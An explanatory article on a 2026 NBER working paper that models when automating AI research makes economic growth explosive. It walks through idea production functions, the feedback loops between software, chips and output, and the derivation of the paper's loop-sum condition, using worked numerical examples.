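# The Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model of explosive growth from automated AI research

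## The question the model answers and the growth theory behind it

AI companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, so each system helps build its successor. If AI takes over that research, growth could keep accelerating, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner, or it could fade as new ideas get harder to find. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of the economy to find out which would happen in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

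In the model, growth becomes explosive when the feedback loops from automation are together strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their column for general readers, that on historical estimates of that difficulty, AI would need to do only 13 percent of the tasks in every sector, including research, for this to happen. In one simple simulation, where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, the model reaches a singularity, a date at which its equations give infinite output, within six years.

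The authors are Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, and Thomas Houlden, a doctoral candidate in economics at Columbia University. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation, issued the paper in May 2026 as Working Paper 35155. NBER working papers are circulated for discussion and comment and have not been peer-reviewed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, an earlier essay without equations, drew on mathematical work that Halperin and Houlden had not yet published.

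Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia, on leave to work at the Anthropic Institute, a research body within the AI company. He was among the institute's founding hires, as THE Journal reported in *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026). A note to the authors' column states that he did the research at Virginia. The timing matters because Anthropic is one of the companies that plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

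### Good's argument and its missing step

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic case for runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

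The premises imply a sequence of improvements but don't determine how long each one takes. If the second improvement is twice as hard as the first, and the machine working on it is only one and a half times as good as its predecessor, the second improvement takes a third longer. If that pattern continues, the machines keep improving forever without an explosion.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), reduced the matter to one equation. With S for the quality of AI software, and with the notation of the newer paper, it reads:

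dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which the software improves. Dividing both sides by S gives the software's growth rate, S^(−β), which falls as S rises if β is positive and increases with S if β is negative. In this one-line version, β is the net result of ideas becoming harder to find, which raises it, and the software becoming better at finding them, which lowers it.

Under this equation, each doubling of S takes 2^β times as long as the one before. The doubling times below illustrate this, assuming the first doubling takes 12 months in every case. They are calculated from the equation and are not results from either paper.

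| β | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | just under 2 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 1,023 years |

When β is zero, the software improves exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. When β is 1, it improves by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. It still has no upper limit, but a thousandfold gain takes a thousand years.

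In the top row, by contrast, the doubling times of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic, or explosive, and month 24 is the singularity. The singularity is a property of the equation, not a forecast that anything will become infinite, and some limit that the equation omits would presumably take effect first. Aghion and colleagues call hyperbolic growth a Type II explosion. In a Type I explosion, which is milder, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date.

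Even when β is negative, the singularity can take a long time to arrive. At β = −0.1, by the same arithmetic, the first three doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months, and the singularity arrives after about 15 years. For the first few years, this path would be hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth. Davidson and colleagues similarly say that in their own model, output may take many decades to diverge close to the threshold.

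### Where ideas come from

To say anything about the sign of β, one has to pull apart the two forces inside it. The tool for this is the idea production function, an equation that relates progress to the people working on it. It goes back to Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time implied "scale effects", meaning that more research should bring faster growth. Jones argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model that fitted. In the form that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, later gave it, applied here to software, it is:

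growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

R is research effort, which in the original theory means the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures the parallelization penalty, the loss from having many people work at once. If λ = 1, there is no penalty, and twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.5, they make it only 41 percent faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work. From here on, the exponent β measures only diminishing returns, or how quickly ideas in a field get harder to find as the field advances, which is a narrower meaning than it had in Good's equation. If β = 1, the same team achieves half the growth rate once the technology is twice as advanced. If β = 3, it achieves an eighth.

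Now ask what it takes to keep the growth rate steady. As S rises, the factor S^(−β) shrinks, and R^λ has to grow just fast enough to make up for it. That happens when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S, which rearranges to:

growth rate of S = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, written r. If research effort grows by 1 percent a year, the technology grows by r percent a year in the long run. For example, if r is one third and the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, the technology grows by 1 percent a year in the long run.

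A constant growth rate requires a growing number of researchers. If the number stays fixed, they keep making discoveries, but each one adds a smaller percentage than the last, and the growth rate falls towards zero. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on something the model takes as given, chiefly the growth of the population that supplies the researchers.

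In the 2021 review, Jones thinks it unlikely that better researchers could substitute for more researchers. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, twenty years of schooling raises productivity by a fixed amount once, and the next generation, with the same schooling, is no more productive than the last. The theory also allows most observed growth to come from sources other than population growth. By Jones's accounting, population growth contributed only about 20 percent of US growth since 1950. The rest came from rising education, a better allocation of talent and a larger share of people in research, and Jones infers that growth could slow markedly once these gains run out.

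AI changes the argument because it is a research input that can grow without more people. In the extreme case, AI does all the research, and research effort is proportional to the quality of the software. Replacing R with S then gives a growth rate of S^λ × S^(−β), or S^(λ−β), where β − λ is the net figure in Good's equation. Every doubling of S increases the research effort but also makes the remaining ideas harder to find. The first effect is stronger if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1.

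Whether r exceeds 1 depends heavily on the field. In their literature review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) cite an estimate of about one third for the US economy as a whole. They conclude that, at that value, automating research while people still do the other work would not sustain even exponential growth with a constant population. Estimates for computer chips and AI software are higher, so a model that treats those fields separately can produce a different result from one that groups all ideas together.

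Fully endogenous growth theories explain the same history differently. In these theories, a fixed population can sustain constant growth, and something other than diminishing returns explains why growth has not accelerated as the number of researchers has risen. For example, experiments may have to be run one after another, so that extra researchers barely help, in which case λ and β would both be near zero. Trammell and Korinek point out that the standard estimates recover only the ratio between λ and β, so they cannot be used to distinguish a pair of tiny values from a pair of large ones. If the fully endogenous account is right and also applies to machines, adding many automated researchers would raise growth only up to a ceiling. Davidson and colleagues build on semi-endogenous theory, so their results depend on it being right on this point. Working in parallel may reduce productivity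 less for AI than for people, because AI can work as one large integrated system rather than as separate minds, but that is a conjecture about λ and nobody has measured it.

### Production and steady growth

Research is only part of the model. It also needs a rule for how machines, people and ideas combine to make goods, and the main version uses the commonest one in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

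Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, A is general technology, K is capital such as buildings and machines, and L is labour. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent. If α is one third, 1 percent more capital raises output by a third of a percent, and doubling capital with the same workforce raises output by 26 percent.

In a competitive economy, each exponent also equals the share of income that its input earns. Trammell and Korinek use a capital share of 33 percent in one example, which leaves 67 percent for labour. Labour's share, 1−α, matters for growth because capital is made from output. When technology improves, the economy produces more and invests more, and the added machines raise output again. Aghion and colleagues show that output per person grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. At a labour share of 67 percent, 1 percent growth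 in technology sustains about 1.5 percent growth in output per person.

The same formula can describe people and AI sharing a job. In a model that Zeira published in 1998, production consists of many tasks, machines take over some of them, and the exponent on machines is the share they have taken. If AI does 20 percent of the tasks in a sector, 1 percent more AI work raises the combined output of AI and people by 0.2 percent, no matter how much AI work there is already. This is a strong assumption because it means that the tasks left to people never stop additional AI work from raising output.

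An economy with none of this automation tends towards a balanced growth path, on which every quantity grows at its own constant rate. The United States has looked much like this, with income per person growing by around 2 percent a year for 150 years. Trammell and Korinek caution against treating such steady growth as a law. Over a longer span, constant growth looks like a recent anomaly, because world growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution.

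### From one technology to several

Aghion and colleagues had already gone beyond the single self-improving machine. They joined a Cobb-Douglas economy to research that was partly automated, and found that a singularity does not require machines to do everything. Write fY for the share of tasks automated in producing goods, fA for the share automated in research, and σ (sigma) for the percentage by which 1 percent more ideas raises output. Their condition for a singularity, in the notation used above, is:

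[σ / (1−fY)] × [fA / β] > 1

In the paper's example, machines do half the tasks in both activities and β is one half. The left side is then 2σ, so growth explodes if σ is above one half, even though people still do half of all the work.

The result depends on β, and a good deal of evidence suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. This may be partly because researchers have to spend ever longer mastering what others have discovered, a burden that an AI able to absorb far more knowledge might escape. It may also be partly because the easy discoveries are made first. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing. Better AI might fix the fishermen, but "it wouldn't change what is in the pond."

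Their condition has one stock of ideas and one research sector, but AI progress draws on at least two, hardware and software, and both have advanced quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds a year since 2012. Chips and algorithms come from different researchers facing different diminishing returns, and each makes the other more useful. The new model gives software, hardware and general technology separate idea production functions, lets AI take a different share of the tasks in each, and feeds part of the economy's output back into more computing power. Trammell and Korinek describe a 2025 version of it as a generalization of the earlier condition. Whether growth explodes in the model depends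 on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each field, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector.

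## The two feedback loops and what automation adds to them

A feedback loop accelerates growth only if it is strong enough that doubling the input more than doubles the output. Forethought gives the example of a system that turns 200 units of input into 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of the output, so its input grows by 1 percent per period. If 400 units of input yield 40 units of output, the system reinvests 4 units instead of 2, and growth is still 1 percent. If output instead quadruples each time the input doubles, growth rises from 1 percent to 2 percent and then to 4 percent.

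Davidson and colleagues study two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research makes research in another field more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more capital, which helps with research. The paper presents a small model of each loop before combining them.

### Software and chips

Better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips let software researchers run more and larger experiments. Davidson and colleagues cite AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that works out where to place a chip's components, as an example of software improving hardware. Google has used it in designing several generations of its AI processors. AlphaChip handles only one step of chip design, so it is evidence that better software can improve hardware, but it doesn't show by how much.

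With a fixed number of researchers in each field, and leaving out constants, the two-field model looks like this:

growth rate of S = H^p × S^(−βS)

growth rate of H = S^q × H^(−βH)

S is software and H is hardware quality, as before, and each field has its own rate of diminishing returns. The new terms are the spillovers p and q. If q is 0.5, software that is 1 percent better makes chip research 0.5 percent faster, so hardware that was improving by 10 percent a year would improve by 10.05 percent.

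Both βS and βH are positive, so either field on its own would slow down. Together they produce explosive growth if:

p × q > βS × βH

If chips get 1 percent better, software research speeds up by p percent, and software can then improve by p/βS percent before research slows to its original pace. Better software also speeds up chip research, so chips can improve by q/βH percent for every percent that software has gained. One full trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original improvement by (p × q)/(βS × βH). If this number is above one, each trip adds more than the last, and if it is below one, the additions shrink toward zero.

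The table below shows the effect on growth when βS and βH are both 1, the two spillovers are equal, and both technologies initially grow by 10 percent a year. These values are invented to illustrate the condition and do not come from the paper.

| Year | Growth rate if p = q = 0.75 | If p = q = 1 | If p = q = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 10% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 10% | 20% |
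| 30 | 5.7% | 10% | 40% |
| 40 | 5.0% | 10% | infinite |

In this symmetrical case, the growth rate g follows the equation dg/dt = (p − 1) × g². The rate is squared because technologies that grow faster both help each other more quickly and use up their easy ideas more quickly. If the help is stronger (p > 1), the growth rate rises faster and faster, reaching infinity in year 40. If the difficulty of finding new ideas is stronger (p < 1), the growth rate takes 40 years to halve, because its decline slows as it falls.

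The spillovers need not be equal, because only their product matters. With both β values still at 1, spillovers of 2 in one direction and 0.6 in the other cause an explosion, since their product is 1.2. If the weaker one drops to 0.4, the product is 0.8 and growth fades. If software doesn't help chip designers at all, there is no loop, however much better chips help software researchers.

### More than two technologies

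Proposition 1 of the paper extends the condition to any number of research fields. It uses a feedback matrix, a grid of numbers with a row and a column for each field. In one form of the matrix, each entry is the percentage by which the row's field can advance in the long run when the column's field improves by 1 percent. This is the spillover between the two fields divided by the receiving field's β, the same quantity as p/βS above.

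Here is such a matrix for three fields, again with invented numbers:

| Field that benefits | 1% better software | 1% better chips | 1% better materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Chips | 0.6% | 0 | 0.6% |
| Materials | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0 |

If all three fields become 1 percent better, each gains 0.6 percent from each of the other two, or 1.2 percent in total. In the next round each gains 1.44 percent, and so on. The factor by which improvements grow per round, here 1.2, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. Growth is explosive when this factor exceeds one. When it equals one, a fixed number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth, as in the middle column of the earlier table. When it is below one, sustained growth requires a growing number of researchers, and the economy tends towards a balanced growth path.

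No two of these fields could produce an explosion alone, because an improvement that passes from one to the other and back is multiplied by only 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The third field adds more routes back to where an improvement started, and these are enough to cause an explosion. A forecast based on one field or one pair at a time can therefore miss an explosion that all three would produce together.

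If the eigenvalue is above one, there is a set of proportions between the fields' growth rates at which every field gains more from the others than it loses to its own diminishing returns. When one field lags behind its proportion, the others are growing relatively fast and speed it up. This effect gets stronger as they grow faster, so the slowest field's growth rate increases at a speed at least proportional to its own square. It therefore reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the right-hand column of the earlier table. If the eigenvalue is below one, whichever field has got ahead of its proportion slows down, because the others don't contribute enough to sustain its growth.

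Economists had used such networks before, but with assumptions that exclude this outcome. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, asked how a country should divide its research budget between fields when discoveries in one field help others. In their model, as in the one above, a field's researchers draw on the knowledge of every field, and each kind of knowledge has its own exponent. Liu and Ma require the exponents in each field to add up to one, which makes the largest eigenvalue one and, they write, "implies sustained and nonexplosive growth". If all fields become 1 percent more advanced, researchers then produce 1 percent more new ideas, just enough to keep the growth rate constant.

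Their model also differs in that a field's growth rate depends on the logarithm of the flow of new ideas, so doubling the flow adds a fixed number of percentage points to growth instead of doubling it. Their equations imply that if the exponents add up to more than one, growth would accelerate without limit but would not become infinite at any date, which is the milder Type I explosion. Whether a singularity occurs therefore depends on how research effort turns into progress as well as on the strength of the links between fields.

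Liu and Ma started from a stable growth path, which was convenient for their own question. Their data are more directly useful for studying explosive growth, because they help show whether the links between fields exist. They traced the citations between more than 36 million patents in 131 classes of technology, and found computing and semiconductors among the fields on which the rest of the network depends most. To separate real spillovers from shocks that hit several fields at once, they used changes in tax rules that made research cheaper in some fields than in others. Innovation in a field responded to earlier innovation in the fields it cites, but not to innovation in the fields that cite it. This evidence suggests that spillovers are real but directional, and a feedback loop needs them to run both ways.

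Spillovers between fields may also be small. Ngai and Samaniego (2008), in *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, also used patent citations and found relatively weak spillovers between industries. Spillovers within an industry were large, and mostly passed from one firm to another. If p and q were both 0.2, for example, their product would be 0.04, and two fields with equal diminishing returns could produce explosive growth only if β in each were below 0.2. Returns that diminish so slowly would be unusual. But citations record people learning from each other's discoveries. Once AI does part of the research, better software has the same effect as adding researchers, so the link between fields can be much stronger.

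### Output, capital and research

The economic loop builds on the loop between capital and output, which Davidson and colleagues describe as the only one in an economy without AI. With a capital share α of 0.4, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent directly, then by 0.4 percent through added capital, then by 0.16 percent, and so on. The total is 1.67 percent, matching the multiplier 1/(1−α) from the previous section. Diminishing returns to capital make each round smaller than the last, so this loop does not produce runaway growth.

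Labour provides most of the input to production and nearly all of the input to research, but today higher output does not create more labour, so labour forms no feedback loop. Trammell and Korinek contrast it with capital, which accumulates with output. A richer country can buy more machines with its extra income, but being richer does not give it more people.

For most of history, more food allowed more children to survive, so extra output became extra people, who farmed more land and also thought of better ways to farm it. Forethought counts five doublings of the human population between the year 0, when it was about 200 million, and 2000, when it was around 6.4 billion. They took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Each doubling was shorter than the one before even though it added twice as many people, as happens when a feedback loop is above the threshold. The loop stopped working when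 higher incomes no longer led to larger families.

Some of the output does reach research today, because researchers use laboratories, instruments and computers. Write κ (kappa) for capital's share in research. Leaving out constants and the fixed number of researchers, general technology then follows:

growth rate of A = K^κ × A^(−βA)

Together with the production function from the previous section, this makes a complete circuit. Better technology raises output, output buys capital, and capital speeds up the search for better technology. Growth is explosive if:

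κ > βA × (1−α)

Davidson and colleagues use a labour share of 0.6, a capital share in research of 0.1 and a βA of 3.1, which comes from estimates for the US economy. The left side is then 0.1 and the right side is 3.1 × 0.6 = 1.86, so the left side is far too small for an explosion.

This feedback loop is weak. If technology improves by 1 percent, output and capital end up 1.67 percent higher once investment has caught up. Research capital also rises by 1.67 percent, but since capital does only a tenth of the research, research effort rises by just 0.17 percent. Because ideas get harder to find so quickly, this supports a further improvement in technology of only about 0.05 percent, roughly a nineteenth of the original one. The loop would stay weak under any plausible correction to the three numbers, which fits the long record of steady growth in industrial countries.

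*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) reaches the same condition for capital and ideas in a slightly more general form. It calls the strength of one full circuit of the feedback loop the "loop gain". In the notation above, the loop gain is κ / [βA × (1−α)], and growth is explosive when it exceeds one.

Davidson and colleagues describe Ngai and Samaniego (2011), in *Accounting for research and productivity growth across industries*, as assuming constant returns, as Liu and Ma did. However, the 2008 working paper that preceded the article has a different restriction. For a balanced growth path to exist, it requires diminishing returns in research to outweigh the help that research gets from capital. In the symbols above, this means βA × (1−α) > κ, with averages taken over the industries that make capital goods, which is the explosion condition with the inequality reversed.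 Population growth then determines long-run growth in their model, as in other semi-endogenous theories. Ngai and Samaniego had good reason to study only this case, since they wanted to explain why productivity grew faster in some US industries than in others during a century of stable growth.

### Moving tasks from people to machines

Automation can push an economy past the threshold for explosive growth by changing the exponents. Davidson and colleagues model this with Zeira's task framework, in which the exponent on capital is the share of tasks that machines do. If machines do four of ten equally important tasks, doubling the number of machines multiplies output by 2^0.4, a rise of 32 percent. If they take over two more tasks, the exponent becomes 0.6, and doubling the machines raises output by 52 percent. If they do all ten, doubling the machines doubles output, and capital no longer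 has the diminishing returns that kept the ordinary capital loop stable.

The exponent depends on which tasks machines do, not on how well they do them. Doubling how well machines perform a task raises output once, but automating another task makes every later addition to the stock of machines more valuable. The paper's conditions therefore include automation shares but not AI's productivity at each task.

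AI counts as capital in the model because firms can get more work from it by buying more chips. When AI takes over a share f of the tasks that people do, the amount of work done on those tasks starts to grow with output. This strengthens the existing loop between capital and output in production, and nearly creates a new loop in research, where capital now does only a tenth of the work.

We can work out the size of the effect in the single-technology economy above by assuming that AI takes over the same share of labour's tasks in production and in research. The results below follow from the paper's three numbers but are not the paper's own.

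| Share of labour's tasks that AI takes over | Labour's share in production | Capital's share in research, AI included | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.67 |

The gain rises slowly at first and then steeply, because automation raises the numerator and lowers the denominator at the same time. It passes one when AI has taken over about 64 percent of labour's tasks. Well before that, automation makes growth more responsive to outside improvements in technology. At a gain of 0.59, a 1 percent improvement grows to about 2.4 percent after all the rounds of feedback, compared with 1.06 percent without automation.

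Automating only one of the two activities has much less effect. If AI did all general research and people kept their present share of production, the loop gain would be 1/1.86, or 0.54, so growth would not explode. If AI automated only labour's tasks in production, it would have to take over about 95 percent of them for growth to explode. The 64 percent threshold for automating both activities together is about five times the 13 percent in the paper's headline result. Most of that difference comes from software and chips, which a model with one kind of technology does not treat separately.

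Automation changes the technological loop in a similar way. When people do all the chip research, the spillover q measures how much they benefit from better software. If AI does half the tasks in chip research and there is no parallelization penalty, a 1 percent improvement in software raises research effort by 0.5 percent, even if it doesn't help the people doing the other tasks. AI also works on software research, so better software contributes to further software improvements, a loop that the two-field model above didn't include.

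When the same pool of AI labour works in every field, the strengths of the feedback loops add up instead of multiplying. Forethought applies this rule to fully automated AI research, where progress accelerates if the loops' returns to research, r, sum to more than one. Two fields with an r of 0.6 each would slow down separately but accelerate together. The full model's explosion condition is a sum of this kind, with one term for production and one for each of the three technologies.

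Physical work can create a feedback loop without any new ideas. Forethought argues that if robots can build chip factories, power stations and more robots, then doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, and any improvement in the robots pushes the loop over the threshold. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, Forethought puts the chance that this loop alone would accelerate at very roughly 80 percent. That figure is a judgement, and it assumes that robots do all the work of making chips.

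One objection is that investment cannot produce more land or raw materials. Trammell and Korinek examine an economy in which machines do everything people used to do but natural resources account for a fixed 5 percent of income. If technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model, this economy grows exponentially rather than explosively, although more than ten times as fast as before.

That result depends on technology arriving at a steady rate. If machines also did the research, the formula above would give a loop gain of 1/(3.1 × 0.05), or about 6.5, for a βA of 3.1. Growth would then explode despite the fixed supply of land, because a small resource share slows the loop but doesn't stop it.

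The limit is harder if nothing can substitute well for the scarce resource. Trammell and Korinek accept that the resource would then eventually hold output back, but they doubt this will happen soon, because natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth.

### Depreciation and saving

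The conditions above do not include depreciation, so a loop that runs through capital does not first have to be strong enough to replace capital that wears out and chips that become obsolete within years. The clearest explanation is in the document by Jones, most of which is the work of an AI model. The proof of a similar condition in the 2019 paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones contained an error. Philip Trammell pointed it out and supplied a correct proof, but Jones suspected that there was a neater one. In December 2025, Jones put the problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which found a neater proof.

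The proof first rescales capital and ideas, replacing K with K^(1−α) and, in the notation used here for ideas, A with A^βA. This removes each quantity's own diminishing returns from its equation, so the speed at which rescaled capital grows depends only on the level of technology, and the speed at which rescaled technology grows depends only on the level of capital. Combining the two equations shows that rescaled technology grows at least as fast as a constant times some power of itself. That power is greater than one exactly when the loop gain is greater than one. In that case, technology reaches infinity at a finite date, like the self-improving machine in the top row of the first table in the previous section.

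Depreciation adds one term to the capital equation, a loss of a fixed percentage of the stock each year. If the loss is 5 percent, it cancels more than half of new investment when that investment adds 8 percent a year to the stock, but only a sixteenth when it adds 80 percent. In explosive growth, investment rises without limit relative to the existing stock, so depreciation matters less and less.

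Ideas in the model do not wear out. Even if the capital stock shrinks at first, the remaining capital keeps adding to technology, and better technology raises investment until it exceeds depreciation. Depreciation can therefore delay the singularity but not prevent it. The delay might still matter a good deal for predicting whether the singularity is six years away or twenty.

The model also assumes that the economy saves and invests a constant share of its output, whereas in reality people decide how much to save. Davidson and colleagues regard this simplification as harmless. A constant savings rate multiplies investment by the same number at every date, so it affects how fast the economy grows but not the exponents that determine whether growth is explosive. The assumption could mislead only if people saved a shrinking share of output as growth took off, for example because they expected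 to be much richer soon.

Trammell and Korinek explain why this is unlikely to stop growth from accelerating. They consider an economy in which machines can replace people completely and the return on capital keeps rising. An example that is not theirs illustrates the incentive to save. If the return starts at 5 percent and itself grows by 5 percent a year, a dollar saved today becomes about 5.60 dollars after 20 years, nearly 600 after 40 and more than 190 million after 60. At a constant 5 percent return, it would become 20 dollars after 60 years.

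How people respond depends on how strongly they prefer an even level of consumption over time. Economists represent the strength of this preference with η (eta), where a higher value means a stronger preference. In the standard theory of saving, which Trammell and Korinek use, consumption grows in line with the accumulated return raised to the power 1/η, reduced somewhat by impatience. With an η of 2 and impatience of 2 percent a year, the people in the example would plan for consumption to rise more than 7,000-fold over the 60 years. Only an economy that keeps investing could deliver this, so saving cannot have stopped. The argument works for any fixed η. It fails only if η rises so fast as people get richer that they no longer postpone consumption even for enormous returns.

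In their case, machines replace people entirely, so it supports the assumption for a partly automated economy only by analogy. Saving could also change because automation moves income between groups. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on wages save less than those who live mainly on capital, which suggests that a shift towards capital income would raise the savings rate. In some other models, however, retirees own most of the capital and are eager to spend it, so the same shift could lower the rate.

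## The combined model and its condition for explosive growth

In the combined model, one pool of AI labour works in four sectors: goods production, software research, chip research and general research. The size of the pool depends on how good the software and chips are and how much the economy has spent on chips. Progress in any sector can therefore enlarge the pool, and a larger pool speeds up every sector in which AI does some of the work.

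### The equations

Goods come from general technology, capital and labour, combined in the Cobb-Douglas form described earlier:

Y = A × K^α × EY^(1−α)

The only change is that EY, the effective labour in goods production, replaces the number of workers. It combines people and AI:

EY = LY^(1−fY) × CY^fY

LY is the number of people making goods, CY is the AI labour assigned to goods, and fY is the share of tasks that AI does. Each research sector has an equation of the same form, with its own automation share fS, fH or fA. If AI does 20 percent of the tasks in a sector, doubling the AI labour there raises effective labour by 15 percent, and doubling the number of people raises it by 74 percent.

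The automation shares are constants that the user of the model has to supply. Better software increases AI's output on the tasks it already performs, but never lets it take on new ones. The slides for an early version of the model, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025), list automation that responds to economic conditions among its omissions.

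AI labour itself is the product of hardware and software:

C = X × S

X is the stock of computing hardware, measured by how many calculations it can perform. Under this equation, halving the computing that software needs for a given task has the same effect as doubling the hardware.

The three technologies follow the idea production function from the first section, with effective labour in place of researchers:

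growth rate of S = ES^λS × S^(−βS)

growth rate of H = EH^λH × H^(−βH)

growth rate of A = EA^λA × A^(−βA)

This model leaves out laboratory equipment, which had a small role in the model of the economic loop, and the direct spillovers p and q. Better chips help software researchers only by supplying more AI labour, and better software helps chip designers in the same way.

Finally, there are two kinds of capital, ordinary capital and computing hardware:

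dK/dt = sK × Y − δK × K

dX/dt = sX × H × Y − δX × X

Each year the economy invests a constant share of its output in each kind (sK and sX) and loses a constant percentage of each stock to wear and obsolescence (δK and δX). The second equation also contains H because the computing power a dollar buys depends on the quality of the chips on sale. If chip quality doubles, new spending buys twice as much computing power, but chips already installed do not improve.

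Chip quality must enter the model only once. The slides include it in the equations for both the stock of chips and AI labour, which, read literally, would double the hardware term in the condition for explosive growth. The condition on the same slides includes it only once, so the repetition looks like a notation error.

The model also keeps the division of people and AI labour between sectors constant, although a sensible planner might move researchers towards the most productive field as technology changes. According to the slides, however, the best division of researchers is constant in a simpler model with two research fields and Cobb-Douglas production.

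### From the equations to the condition

A patient reader can derive the explosion condition with two rules. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, and when a quantity has an exponent, its growth rate is multiplied by that exponent. Suppose the economy is on a balanced growth path, with the number of people in every sector growing at a rate n and AI labour growing at a rate gC. Effective labour in each sector then grows at:

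f × gC + (1−f) × n

In the long run, each technology grows at r times the growth rate of its research effort. For software, this gives:

gS = rS × [fS × gC + (1−fS) × n]

Chips and general technology have the same equation with their own values of r and f.

For output, the Cobb-Douglas function gives gY = gA + α × gK + (1−α) × [fY × gC + (1−fY) × n]. On a balanced path, capital grows as fast as output. If it didn't, investment would become a larger or smaller fraction of the existing stock, and the growth rate of capital would change. Replacing gK with gY and dividing by 1−α gives:

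gY = gA/(1−α) + fY × gC + (1−fY) × n

By the same reasoning, the stock of hardware grows at gY + gH, because spending on it rises with output and each dollar buys more as chips improve. Adding the growth of software gives the growth of AI labour:

gC = gY + gH + gS

Every part of the right-hand side is now a multiple of either gC or n. Collecting the multiples of gC on the left produces:

gC × (1 − loop sum) = n × [(1−fY) + (1−fS) × rS + (1−fH) × rH + (1−fA) × rA/(1−α)]

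where

loop sum = fY + fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA/(1−α)

The right-hand side of the main equation is what population growth contributes through the tasks people still do. The feedback loops amplify this contribution by a factor of 1/(1 − loop sum), which is 2 at a loop sum of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At a loop sum of one, the left-hand side is zero but the right-hand side is positive as long as the population grows and people do some of the work, so no constant growth rate can satisfy the equation. Above one, only a negative rate could satisfy it, which is impossible because ideas in this model are never lost.

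With a constant population, the right-hand side of the equation is zero. If the loop sum is below one, the only possible constant growth rate is then zero, so technology keeps improving but by an ever smaller percentage. If the loop sum is exactly one, any constant growth rate satisfies the equation.

This argument rules out steady growth above the line but does not show that growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Davidson and colleagues state the condition for that stronger result, a loop sum greater than one, as Corollary 3. The slides derive it by assuming that capital and chips wear out completely in each period, so both stocks depend only on current spending. Substitution then eliminates output and AI labour, leaving a network of three technologies (software, chips and general technology) to which the result about feedback matrices applies.

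In the matrix form used in the previous section, that network has a simple structure. All three fields draw on the same pool of AI labour, so its rows are multiples of one another, and the largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is just the sum of its diagonal entries. For an fY below one, a calculation that is not in the slides puts it at:

[fS × rS + fH × rH + fA × rA/(1−α)] / (1−fY)

This is greater than one exactly when the loop sum is greater than one. Assuming full depreciation of capital only simplifies the algebra, since depreciation doesn't affect the threshold, for the reason given in Jones's document.

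The older results are special cases. Without automated research on software and chips, the condition becomes fA × rA > (1−α) × (1−fY), which Aghion and colleagues found for a single technology. With the labour share and βA from the earlier table for the economic loop, and no parallelization penalty, the threshold is 65 percent automation in both activities. The table's threshold was 64 percent with laboratory equipment included, so leaving the equipment out makes little difference.

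### How extra AI labour produces more AI labour

Each term in the loop sum is a route by which 1 percent more AI labour eventually leads to further AI labour.

The simplest feedback loop runs through software. If AI labour rises by 1 percent, effective labour in software research rises by fS percent, and software eventually improves by fS × rS percent. AI labour is hardware times software, so it rises by the same percentage as software. The feedback loop through chips works the same way, except that the gain arrives only as the economy buys new chips.

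The goods route needs no new ideas. One percent more AI labour raises effective labour in production by fY percent. Since labour's exponent is 1−α, output at first rises by (1−α) × fY percent. Investment in ordinary capital then multiplies this gain by 1/(1−α), so the two factors cancel and output ends up fY percent higher. The economy spends a constant share of output on chips, so AI labour also rises by fY percent.

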